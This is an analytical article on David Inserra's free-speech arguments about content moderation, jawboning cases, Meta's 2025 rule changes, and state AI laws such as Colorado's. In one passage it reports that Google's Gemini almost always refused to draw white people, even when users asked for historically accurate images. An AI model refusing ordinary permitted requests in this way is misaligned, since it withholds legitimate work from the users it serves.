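# David Inserra on free speech and the regulation of AI

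## Inserra's career and his view of content moderation

David Inserra is an American policy analyst who works on free expression and technology at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. He writes about what online companies let people say and how far governments may influence those decisions. In his view, most American laws and bills on deepfakes (realistic computer-made images, audio or video of things a person never said or did), AI-generated election content and AI models restrict lawful speech. He argues that existing law, competition between companies and public education would handle the harms better.

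Before joining Cato, Inserra spent four years in content moderation at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, where he helped write and enforce the rules about what users may post. Many of his arguments about AI apply his arguments about content moderation to a newer technology.

### From homeland security to Meta and Cato

Inserra earned a degree in government and economics at the College of William & Mary and a master's in public policy at George Mason University. In 2012 he joined the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, where he covered counterterrorism, immigration and cybersecurity and kept a timeline of Islamist terror plots against the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *David Inserra* gives his title as policy analyst for homeland security and cyber policy. An article on his team, *Heritage's Homeland Security Team is Leading the Conversation*, lists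 his projects as reforming the refugee programme, privatising airport security and "active cyber defense", and does not include online speech among them.

He had left Heritage by October 2019, when he started at Meta. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, recalls that on his first day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, praised free expression in a speech at Georgetown University. According to his official Cato Institute biography, *David Inserra*, his areas at Meta were hate speech, violent speech, and restricted goods and services. He also supported the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. By the autumn of 2023 he was writing as Cato's fellow for free expression and technology.

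### What the law forbids, and to whom

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits governments, not private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. If a legislature orders the deletion, the user does have a claim, and a court will examine how the law treats speech. Viewpoint discrimination, in which the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion it expresses, is almost always unconstitutional. Most other laws that single out speech by its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws survive that test. Legislatures have more freedom to regulate some long-established categories of speech, such as defamation, fraud and true threats, but speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it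 is false or hateful.

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property claims, and lets them remove material without becoming liable for doing so. Inserra explains the reasoning in *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers*, which the Cato Institute published in May 2024. He says that a newspaper publishes every article it prints, whereas a website's users do the posting and so are responsible for what they post. He adds that an owner's right to refuse a post comes from the First Amendment and property rights, not from Section 230, and in his view it would survive the law's repeal.

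From these rules he draws a distinction between private platforms and government that underlies nearly everything else he writes. He thinks a private platform may set any speech rules it likes, including bad ones, but government may not dictate those rules or press for them informally. He compares a platform to a country club that sets rules for its members, or a bookseller who decides what goes in the shop window. He readily grants that the big platforms are biased, but denies that this entitles the government to correct them.

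In an interview with Human Progress in early 2024, he applied this to laws in Florida and Texas that required large platforms to carry certain speech. The laws' sponsors said they were protecting expression, but Inserra thought they were telling owners what to do with their own property. For people unpersuaded by the constitutional argument, he added that a power to control speech will "almost always end up in someone else's control", and that this will probably be someone disliked by the people who created it.

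The comparison with a newspaper or a bookshop is disputable, because an editor chooses each article before it appears, whereas Facebook chooses almost nothing in advance and Section 230 shields it from most of a publisher's liability. Defenders of the Florida and Texas laws preferred to compare platforms with telephone companies, which have to carry everyone's calls. Inserra answers that a platform's rules are themselves the expression, because they determine what kind of place the platform will be. The Supreme Court broadly took his side in July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, at least for feeds that a platform curates.

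### Why he thinks mandates fail in practice

Inserra also makes a practical argument, which reflects his years at Meta, that a rule is useful only if it is applied consistently. Facebook's rules grew from 292 words in 2005 to 18,662 by the time of the Cato Institute guide, and companies often keep more detailed confidential instructions behind their public rules. In 2022, Meta had about 15,000 human reviewers, working alongside software that scans posts before anyone complains.

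The sentence "I might kill my ex" could be a threat, a joke about a break-up or a lyric by the singer SZA. A company may sincerely want to protect jokes and lyrics but find no test for them that works across millions of posts, so it may settle for a cruder rule that it can enforce. Inserra thinks outsiders often mistake the result for prejudice. He distinguishes innocent mistakes and biased decisions from a third case, in which the moderator applied the rule correctly and the user objects to the rule. For example, Meta may remove a church's advertisement for a support group for people who want to bring their sexuality into line with their religious beliefs. The church may suspect a hostile moderator, but Inserra says it should object to Meta's hate-speech policy, which prohibited offers of services to change a person's sexual orientation.

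According to the Cato Institute guide, Facebook removed over 115 million items between April and June 2023, excluding spam and fake accounts. At that rate, even if 99.9 percent of its decisions were right, it would make nearly half a million mistakes a year. Inserra chose the 99.9 percent for illustration, so his calculation shows that some lawful and harmless posts will always be removed, but not how many. He is less careful about automation. He writes that in some categories technology detected and removed 99 percent of the offending material without human involvement, yet the same guide describes software that passes suspect posts to human reviewers. His figure therefore conflates detecting a post automatically with deciding automatically to remove it.

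A law that requires platforms to remove hate speech or disinformation gives them a reason to remove lawful speech too. The terms are vague, the posts number in the billions, and fines under the European Union's Digital Services Act can reach 6 percent of a company's global revenue, so a company may risk far more by leaving up an unlawful post than by deleting a lawful one. Lawyers call it collateral censorship when an intermediary removes lawful speech to avoid liability for unlawful speech. Inserra's example is the aftermath of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when EU officials wrote to platforms about content on the conflict and demanded answers within 24 hours.

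Laws that force platforms to carry speech have a different problem, which is that nobody can say what counts as a viewpoint. The Islamic State, the Ku Klux Klan and people who promote anorexia all have viewpoints. A platform required to be neutral could either host all of them or ban anything that resembles an opinion, leaving its users with trivia. He notes that a narrower duty to host politicians would let any troll escape the rules by declaring a run for office.

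This reasoning is strongest against laws that make a company's liability depend on how individual posts are classified, and much weaker against procedural duties, such as a duty to tell users why a post was removed or to hear an appeal. Inserra himself complains that platforms' rules lack transparency and clarity. He would rely on competition and pressure from free-speech groups to fix this, and he criticizes those groups for staying away while groups that want more removals lobby constantly.

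Competitors have to overcome network effects, the tendency of users to stay on a large network because everyone they know is there. Inserra points to the rise of TikTok, to research from the Stanford Internet Observatory on surges of new users at Parler after other platforms restricted prominent accounts, and to the people who left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. Surges show that some users will leave, but not that a rival can keep them. His better answer is decentralised services such as Bluesky and Mastodon, where users choose among moderation services and can change provider without losing their contacts, much as someone can move from Gmail to Outlook and still email the same people. These services remain far smaller than Facebook, so this part of his case is still a forecast.

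### What only an insider could know

Some of Inserra's claims about Meta, such as the length of its rules or the number of its removals, are easy to check, but his explanation of why the rules took the form they did is harder to verify. In the Cato Institute guide, he describes "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderation work, as a field that opponents of free expression have captured, as an industry can capture its regulator. He says staff on these teams share assumptions and dismiss outside arguments. In his account, managers count a new restriction as "impact" when they decide on promotions, while an employee who blocks one only annoys colleagues. As evidence of the teams' political leanings, he cites campaign donations and "personal experience".

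Inserra reports that over 90 percent of political donations from Meta employees in 2024 went to Democrats. The figure covers only employees who donated, and it covers the whole company, including engineers and salespeople. Readers cannot tell from it how the policy teams reasoned or whether bias changed a particular rule. Inserra says that well-meaning colleagues consistently succumbed to confirmation bias. He sat in the meetings and may be right, but he supplies neither internal drafts nor a comparison of how Meta treated similar posts from left and right, and readers who weren't there would need one or the other to check his claim.

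His point that a team whose job is to find harm will tend to find it is easier to accept on his word, since it does not depend on anyone's politics. He makes a similar observation about fact-checkers. No free-expression group joined Meta's fact-checking programme, he says, so the only people with power over disputed claims already thought such claims should be suppressed. That shows who applied, but not whether their verdicts were wrong.

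### Pressure without a law

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a company to remove or restrict speech, without a law or order requiring it. Inserra's distinction is hardest to apply to jawboning, because a company that gives in to an official may delete the same post as a company that agrees with the official.

In May 2024, the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views the government disfavours. The case concerned a state regulator's pressure on insurers that did business with gun-rights groups. Sperry and Lehmann (2024), in *Vullo and the Dangers of Government Coercion Over Speech*, called the ruling a major victory for free speech and noted that similar facts were about to come before the Court in a social media case.

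That case was *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued federal officials, alleging that the Biden administration pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district court issued a broad injunction, and an appeals court narrowed it but agreed that unlawful pressure had probably occurred. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. To have standing under the Constitution, a plaintiff must show a real injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order could remedy. Calvert (2024), in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri*, stresses that the majority declined to address the substance of the jawboning claims, so the Court did not rule on whether the administration had broken the First Amendment.

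The majority's reasons for denying standing still matter to Inserra's account. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that, for most of the plaintiffs, the Court could not trace particular removals to anything officials had said. The Court also observed that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgment. It added that many of the district court's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous".

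Inserra had relied on the earlier rulings. In *Another court calls out government pressure on Big Tech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on the appeals court's decision, he wrote that the courts had so far agreed that this censorship likely occurred, which was accurate in 2023. The Cato Institute guide went further, saying that the *Murthy* case "has shown" that government pressure can improperly influence moderation. It came out five weeks before the Court ruled against the plaintiffs on standing. In an early 2025 Cato Institute statement on President Trump's executive order against government censorship, he said that Biden-era communications were "not always directly coercive" but had "effectively forced" companies to censor. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because *Vullo* forbids coercion, while the Court has not settled how the law treats lesser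 pressure.

The plaintiffs eventually got a settlement in March 2026, when the Trump administration agreed to a consent decree, which a court enforces. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes a permanent ban on coercion by the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency. DiResta points out that the decree covers only five platforms and only the plaintiffs' own speech. It contains no admission that the allegations were true, even though the administration that signed it had strong political reasons to want them believed.

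Inserra has publicly held Republicans to the same rule. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the Trump-appointed chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, responded to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel by saying that the network could do things "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel within hours. Two months later the Cato Institute's *Experts Available* (2025) highlighted comments in which Inserra and his colleague Brent Skorup had called for an end to the FCC's rule against "news distortion", which they described as "hopelessly subjective". When the FCC opened an early review of ABC's licences in April 2026, Inserra wrote for the Cato Institute that the review was politically motivated and a "dangerous escalation". The FCC gave illegal discrimination at ABC as its reason; Inserra inferred the political motive from the timing, unnamed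 sources and the president's own demands. In August, in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Inserra* (2026), he rejected Carr's claim that this was ordinary regulation and asked Congress and the courts to restrain the agency's power.

He condemns both administrations, but the evidence against them is unequal. In *Who was president in 2020?*, DiResta compares the Kimmel affair with a letter in which Google acknowledged that Biden officials had urged it to moderate COVID-19 content and said that it had resisted. In the Kimmel case, a regulator made a public threat and the company gave way the same day, whereas Google kept its own policies. Other companies may have been more compliant, but "effectively forced" does not describe what Google reported.

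Inserra's preferred remedy is to make officials report every request to restrict protected speech, with penalties for those who hide one. He argued in the Washington Examiner that lawsuits address only the worst cases, and that most users never learn an official asked for their post to be removed. A flat ban on such requests would be hard to draft, since it might stop the police from reporting child abuse images or an emergency agency from correcting a rumour during a flood.

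In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines, the JAWBONE Act. It would let people sue over jawboning whether or not the censorship succeeded, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. The bill also covers pressure on AI systems and would put summaries of officials' communications on a public website, according to a Cato Institute post. The post supports the bill as a help with the standing problem but warns that early access to government records could burden agencies with speculative suits. The help may be limited because the Constitution requires a concrete injury even when Congress creates a right to sue, and a failed attempt at censorship may not cause one.

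### Meta changes its rules

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta had moderated too much. Botros (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg takes a cue from Elon Musk*, reported that the company would drop its outside fact-checkers and adopt community notes, the system used on Musk's platform X. Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States. It also loosened its hate-speech rules on contested subjects such as immigration and gender, and cut back automated enforcement. Except for illegal and severe material, its systems would wait for a user's report before acting.

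Under community notes, ordinary users write corrections and other users rate them. A note appears only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. This helps prevent one political side from using notes to attack its opponents. But notes on divisive claims may appear late or never, because raters are least likely to agree on them.

In a statement for the Cato Institute, Inserra called the announcement a "bold step" and said people should cheer it. A month later, he wrote that the restrictive rules of the previous years were deliberate policies, not enforcement mistakes. He gave the example of the removal of posts claiming that the coronavirus had leaked from a Chinese laboratory, at a time when scientists had not settled the question. He doubted that new rules would last if the staff and incentives stayed the same. He recommended that Meta audit every policy for its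 effect on speech, use warning screens instead of deleting content, hire people with a wider range of views, and set up a team whose formal job is to argue for leaving content up. He dismissed the transfer of some policy staff to Texas as "little more than symbolic".

He conceded that politics was part of Meta's motive, but treated this mainly as a threat to how long the reform would last. Index on Censorship (2025), a group that campaigns for free expression, thought the announcement was partly meant to win the trust of the incoming Trump administration. Under Inserra's own distinction, the change would be a result of jawboning, in a direction he likes, if Meta feared officials who could punish it, but an exercise of the freedom he defends if Meta acted from conviction. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because of the same difficulty in tracing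 causes.

Other critics attacked the substance of the change. Zuckerberg had justified it by calling the fact-checkers politically biased, but DiResta noted that he gave no examples. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* quoted a critic who argued that much of what fact-checkers flagged was probably spam and clickbait with no political content. The same article pointed out that many community notes cite the fact-checking organisations whose funding Meta had just ended. The old labels also had support across party lines. In a poll that Just Security cites, 63 percent of Republicans favoured warning labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had found false. That support does not show that the labels were accurate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users felt only silenced.

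The most sustained criticism came from the Oversight Board, which Inserra once supported from inside Meta. In the spring of 2025, the Board ruled on 11 cases and asked Meta to assess the human rights impact of the January changes. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza said in the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* that the Board would draw the line where speech was a direct and likely cause of real-world harm. Inserra's test is similar, since he wants Meta to scrap any policy that rests on a weak theory of causation, but he and the Board disagree about how much evidence of harm is enough. A Cato Institute post also criticizes the Board's view of free expression as limited and inconsistent.

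In March 2026 the Oversight Board advised Meta on whether to extend community notes beyond the United States. It found that notes appeared late and in small numbers, and that they depended on reliable information being available elsewhere. It had "serious doubts" about how far they could deal with misinformation linked to harm, and it proposed criteria for keeping them out of some countries. Its advice was conditional because it thought no one could answer Meta's questions without more testing and detailed data on how the notes algorithm behaves in practice. It asked Meta to collect and report those data.

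## AI output as speech, and the case against state AI laws

Inserra's view of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) is much like his view of social media. He thinks companies may set their own rules for it but governments may not. Inserra (2024) makes the case in a Cato Institute briefing paper, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*.

### From a tool of expression to a limit on government

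Inserra notes that people use generative AI to express themselves and to learn. An activist can translate a speech into a language she doesn't know, and a politician can adapt one message to several audiences. According to Salesforce figures he cites from September 2023, about a third of users turned to AI tools to learn about various topics. He therefore sees a rule about what AI may generate as a rule about what people may say and read.

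Inserra dislikes many of the rules that companies have written. In early 2024, Google's Gemini almost always refused to draw white people, even when users asked for historically accurate pictures, and he blames Google's ideological preferences. He thinks AI developers copied restrictive norms from content moderation. When they promise to align their models with human values, he asks who chooses those values. But he accepts that Google has every right to build such a product.

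He expects competition to correct it because chatbots lack the network effects that keep people on Facebook, and a dissatisfied user can open an account with another provider in minutes. Grok is evidence for his view, since Elon Musk's company xAI advertises it as less politically correct than its rivals. But Inserra also predicts that AI tools will become personal to each user, which would make switching harder, because an assistant that has learned someone's history, files and preferences is hard to replace. An employee whose company chose the assistant may not be able to switch.

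Inserra argues that regulation stops competition from working. In his view, rules that are expensive to follow favour companies that already have lawyers and compliance staff, so rivals with more tolerant speech policies never get started. Rules against misinformation, hate speech or bias go further, he argues, and impose one set of values on every model. His American examples include a framework from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have required AI developers to obtain licences, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. He says the order restricted AI development through the Defense Production Act, a law meant for war materials. The order's provisions under that act mainly required developers of the largest models to report training plans and safety-test results to the government, and did not prescribe what a model could say. President Trump revoked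 the order in January 2025.

Inserra cites the European Union as a cautionary example. It has only 3 of the world's 50 largest technology companies and one of the 49 private start-ups worth more than $10 billion. Europe lags by these measures, but the figures don't establish that regulation is the reason. Smaller capital markets and the difficulty of selling across many languages and legal systems may explain much of the gap. The EU had also only just passed its AI Act when he wrote.

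Inserra would have governments presume most uses of AI innocent until someone proves harm. Prosecutors would enforce existing law, for example against a fraudster who uses AI to make a scam more convincing. For much of the remaining governance, he would rely on public education and soft law, meaning non-binding measures such as voluntary codes, agreed best practice and third-party certification. He also wants federal law to preempt, or displace, state law so that developers don't face conflicting state rules. He gives preemption one short paragraph and does not say what federal standard, if any, should replace the state laws.

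### Catastrophic risk as moral panic

The 2024 paper traces fear of AI to films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and compares it with earlier panics over new technology. Inserra mainly criticizes fear of harmful speech and does not examine any argument that people might lose control of advanced AI. The World Economic Forum had consulted 1,490 experts and ranked AI-powered misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of war between states. "Moral panic" plausibly describes that ranking, but it is a poor answer to worries about weapons or loss of control, because a danger that features in films can still be real.

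Inserra does allow exceptions. He says companies should prevent their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons, and that autonomous weapons justify "extreme caution". He does not say whether the law may require companies to take those precautions. Criminal law can punish someone who uses a model to make a pathogen, but usually only after the damage is done. Waiting for clear proof of harm makes sense for scams, which are numerous and whose victims can mostly recover, but much less sense for a rare disaster.

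The evidence has also changed since 2024. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend new safety plans. Mills expects the plans to include reporting of "loss-of-control incidents", such as recently reported hacking events.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

In April 2026, Inserra applied his theory to Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people on grounds such as race, age or disability. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and similar matters. Developers also had to document their precautions and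 report risks of discrimination to the state's attorney general.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Inserra (2026), in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, took the company's side. He argues that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, decides how much weight to give different information and restricts certain answers. He calls these choices "functionally identical" to the decisions of a newspaper's editorial board.

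xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains where such choices enter. In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each prediction. Developers then fine-tune the model on answers they consider good. In xAI's example, a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could select training data until the model names Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player instead of Nikola Jokić. Developers can also add standing instructions, known as a system prompt. Grok's tells it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated".

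Inserra's legal argument relies on four Supreme Court cases. In *Hurley* (1995), the organisers of a Boston parade won the right to exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group despite a state anti-discrimination law. The Court said that speakers do not lose protection by combining many voices, and Inserra thinks AI tools also combine many voices. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) drew on *Hurley* when it treated platforms' curation of their feeds as expression. In *303 Creative* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create designs that expressed messages she rejected. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the Court ruled eight to one for a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors.

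Two of these cases help xAI less than Inserra suggests. He notes that Colorado had conceded in *303 Creative* that the designer's work was expressive, but xAI has to prove that its own work is. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the conversion therapy law discriminated by viewpoint and that the lower courts had applied too weak a test, then returned the case to them. That is narrower than Inserra's account, which says the Court found the law unconstitutional as applied to the counsellor.

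*Chiles* also preserves an exception for speech closely tied to separately unlawful conduct. The counsellor only talked, but if a résumé-screening tool marks down older applicants, an employer might refuse to hire them because of their scores, which anti-discrimination law already forbids. Colorado therefore had a stronger argument for applying the exception to its AI law than to its counselling law.

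Inserra bases his charge of viewpoint discrimination on Colorado's exemption for efforts "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which the state did not count as algorithmic discrimination. He concludes that the state would punish speech supporting discrimination it dislikes while permitting speech supporting discrimination it favours. But he omits the beginning of the clause, which, as xAI's complaint shows, covered expanding "an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those purposes. An employer could use AI to reach more potential applicants, but the clause does not mention preferring some of them once they have applied. The exemption did favour one purpose over others, which partly supports his objection, but it concerned recruitment more than the opinions a chatbot may express.

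Inserra also warns that Google's search summaries, Midjourney's images and the code written by Claude Code would face legal risk. That list is too broad, since the law applied only where a system's output contributed to a consequential decision. xAI more carefully notes that the statute covered any content used as a basis for such a decision, which could include interview questions or a spreadsheet of applicants. The developer of a general chatbot cannot know which conversations will end in a hiring decision, so it might restrict all of them. This supports Inserra's prediction that developers would suppress lawful answers to be safe.

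Inserra applies the same reasoning to Texas, a conservative state that modelled its AI law, TRAIGA, partly on Colorado's. He expects the law's vague duties to make developers restrict their models to please Texan officials, though he concedes that the final version punishes discrimination only where there is some intent to discriminate. That requirement removes much of the problem, because a developer with no such intent has far less reason to censor its model in advance. He is right to warn more generally that if Colorado may decide which answers are harmful, so may a state with the opposite politics.

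### Whose speech is a model's output?

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the *NetChoice* majority in full but wrote separately about the ruling's limits. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. She asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" had then made an expressive choice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog that quotes this passage, agrees with the Court's decision to give platforms a newspaper's freedom over their curated feeds, but calls her concurrence a complication.

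Other readers disagree about how far the doubt extends. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, found that almost every justice doubted that using AI tools is protected speech, at least in content moderation. In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, a podcast from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold argues that Barrett is "wholly wrong" and that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

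Grok's system prompt is a partial answer to Barrett, because people at xAI wrote it to give the model a particular outlook. But nobody at xAI chose Grok's assessment of an individual loan applicant, and perhaps nobody there will ever read it. The comparison with an editorial board therefore fits a model's general design better than its individual answers.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties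 later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

The right to receive speech gives Inserra a stronger argument. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that AI itself has no free speech rights but that human speakers and listeners do. xAI makes a similar argument from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda even though its authors had no First Amendment rights. On this view, a ban on certain chatbot answers can violate the reader's rights even if no person wrote them. The argument is weaker for automated decisions, because even if an employer has a right to read a model's score for an applicant, it has no right to discriminate based on that score.

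Claiming a model's output as the developer's own speech could also expose the developer to more liability, because Section 230 covers only other people's words. Huddleston (2026), in *New Moderator's Dilemma*, describes a federal appeals court decision that used *NetChoice* against a platform, reasoning that if a recommendation algorithm is the company's own speech, Section 230 may not cover it. By the same logic, an AI company that claims authorship of its model's answers would find it harder to deny responsibility for a defamatory one. Huddleston is Inserra's colleague at Cato, but neither Inserra's 2024 paper nor his post on Colorado addresses this risk.

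xAI tried a First Amendment argument again in Minnesota, against a state ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people. A federal court refused to suspend the ban in September 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

### Colorado replaces its law

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that the law would push companies to adjust their systems by race and other traits to eliminate disparities, and that doing so would itself be discriminatory. A court could accept this equal protection argument without deciding whether AI output is speech.

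Three days later, with the state's agreement, a magistrate judge paused enforcement. Colorado may not act on violations of the law, or of any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days of the state adopting final rules. By mid-November, the docket showed neither a request nor a ruling.

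Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which was signed in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General set a hearing on draft rules for 26 October (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and applies the state's existing anti-discrimination laws to automated decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Another firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), notes that the act also replaces mandatory impact assessments with requirements to tell consumers when companies use such systems and to give them more information after an unfavourable decision. The privacy group EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). Colorado has thus moved close to Inserra's preferred remedy, enforcing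 existing law, before any court ruled on his speech argument.

### Safety duties and speech

Inserra has said little about specific bills on catastrophic risk. His 2024 paper does not name California's SB 1047, which legislators were then debating, and his 2026 post does not mention California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. SB 1047 would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a means of shutting down the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

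Inserra's speech argument is weak against a duty to test a model. Checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon is conduct, like crash-testing a car, and so is giving an outside evaluator access. But a law that specifies which questions a model must refuse regulates content. Some statutes regulate both conduct and content. Colorado's new chatbot law requires operators to estimate users' ages and adopt procedures for suicide risk, but it also requires safeguards to protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. His objections apply mainly to those safeguards.

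Reporting duties are harder to classify. In its complaint, xAI attacks Colorado's original disclosure rules as compelled speech and argues that the First Amendment protects a company's right to withhold even facts. A broad ruling for xAI on that claim could endanger SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they treat categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But that requirement forced companies to take positions on contested political terms. A safety-test result is closer to the factual commercial disclosures that *Chiles* distinguishes from viewpoint rules.

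Inserra's economic objection applies more widely, since testing costs money whether or not it restricts speech. But one of the remedies he recommends, third-party certification, resembles a recent safety law. Mills reports that SB 813, signed in 2026, made California the first state to certify independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety claims. Whether Inserra would call that soft law presumably depends on whether developers can decline to take part.

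### Preemption and the case for the states

Congress has not enacted the preemption Inserra wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and EPIC notes that 40 attorneys general had opposed a ten-year ban. President Trump responded in December with an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and asked Congress for a single national standard. An executive order cannot by itself displace state law, and Mills found that no federal AI law existed in October 2026. Federal pressure on states has continued. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's discrimination law after the state had repealed it.

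Colorado's own officials have given some support to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. When Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, he warned that state-by-state regulation could hamper innovation. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who has to defend the law, later called it "really problematic". The law protected Colorado residents wherever the developer worked, and xAI has no office in the state.

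But a patchwork is most harmful when its rules conflict, and Inserra does not identify two state laws that a developer could not obey together. Mills instead describes state laws converging. Connecticut's 2026 act divides duties between developers and the companies that use their systems, much as Colorado does. A developer can often meet several disclosure laws by following the strictest. Conflict is more likely if states start to dictate outputs, so Inserra's case for preemption is stronger against laws that do this than against state AI regulation in general.

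The best argument for state laws is that existing law often cannot work without them. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has little reason to suspect discrimination and little evidence to sue with. Colorado's notices would give her a starting point. Connecticut's act removes another obstacle by stating that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim. States can also correct mistakes quickly, as Colorado did when it replaced its law before the original took effect. Preemption without a federal standard would remove these protections.

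Inserra sees a risk that any power over speech will pass to someone its creators dislike, and a federal standard would carry that risk too. A bad state rule may affect many models, but a national rule about AI output would affect all of them and leave no state with a different policy. A federal law that only barred states from regulating output would avoid this danger.

### Who gains from regulation

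Inserra wrote in 2024 that many large companies had accepted "rent-seeking" regulation, rules they profit from because smaller rivals find compliance harder. He did not name any of these companies or estimate any costs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, provided a concrete case in November 2026 when he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

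Parts of the plan fit the charge. An established developer can afford audits more easily than a poorer challenger, and officials with the power to block training could use it in ways that protect the current leaders. But the waiting period delays whoever has the strongest model and gives competitors time to catch up. Not all large companies want more regulation, either. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is suing to escape Colorado's law.

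A company's motive also doesn't determine whether a rule is worth having, because the same rule may enrich the company that backs it and prevent a disaster. Much depends on which companies the rule covers. SB 1047 set its thresholds at 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in development costs, which would have exempted almost every start-up. To extend his 2024 argument to Amodei's plan, Inserra would need to show that testing and audits would exclude companies that could otherwise afford to train such models.

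## Election deepfakes, misinformation and AI labels

On 14 November 2025 Inserra testified to the Arizona House Ad Hoc Committee on Election Integrity and Florida-Style Voting Systems (Arizona House of Representatives, *Interim Meeting Notice*, 2025), which was considering whether to regulate AI in elections. The committee's chairman, the Republican Alexander Kolodin, had already written one deepfake law.

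Inserra said that people have predicted since at least 2018 that deepfakes would overwhelm the next election, and that this has not happened. He said existing law and quick official corrections dealt with the worst case, in New Hampshire in 2024. He also argued that much AI-made political content is parody or criticism, which the First Amendment protects just as it protects a newspaper cartoon, and that societies get used to fakes. President Taft complained of "fake Taft pictures" in 1911 and a senator proposed to outlaw them, and Photoshop similarly alarmed experts in 1990. Inserra concluded that Arizona should enforce its laws against fraud and harassment, clarify them where anyone doubts that they cover AI, and teach people about elections and AI.

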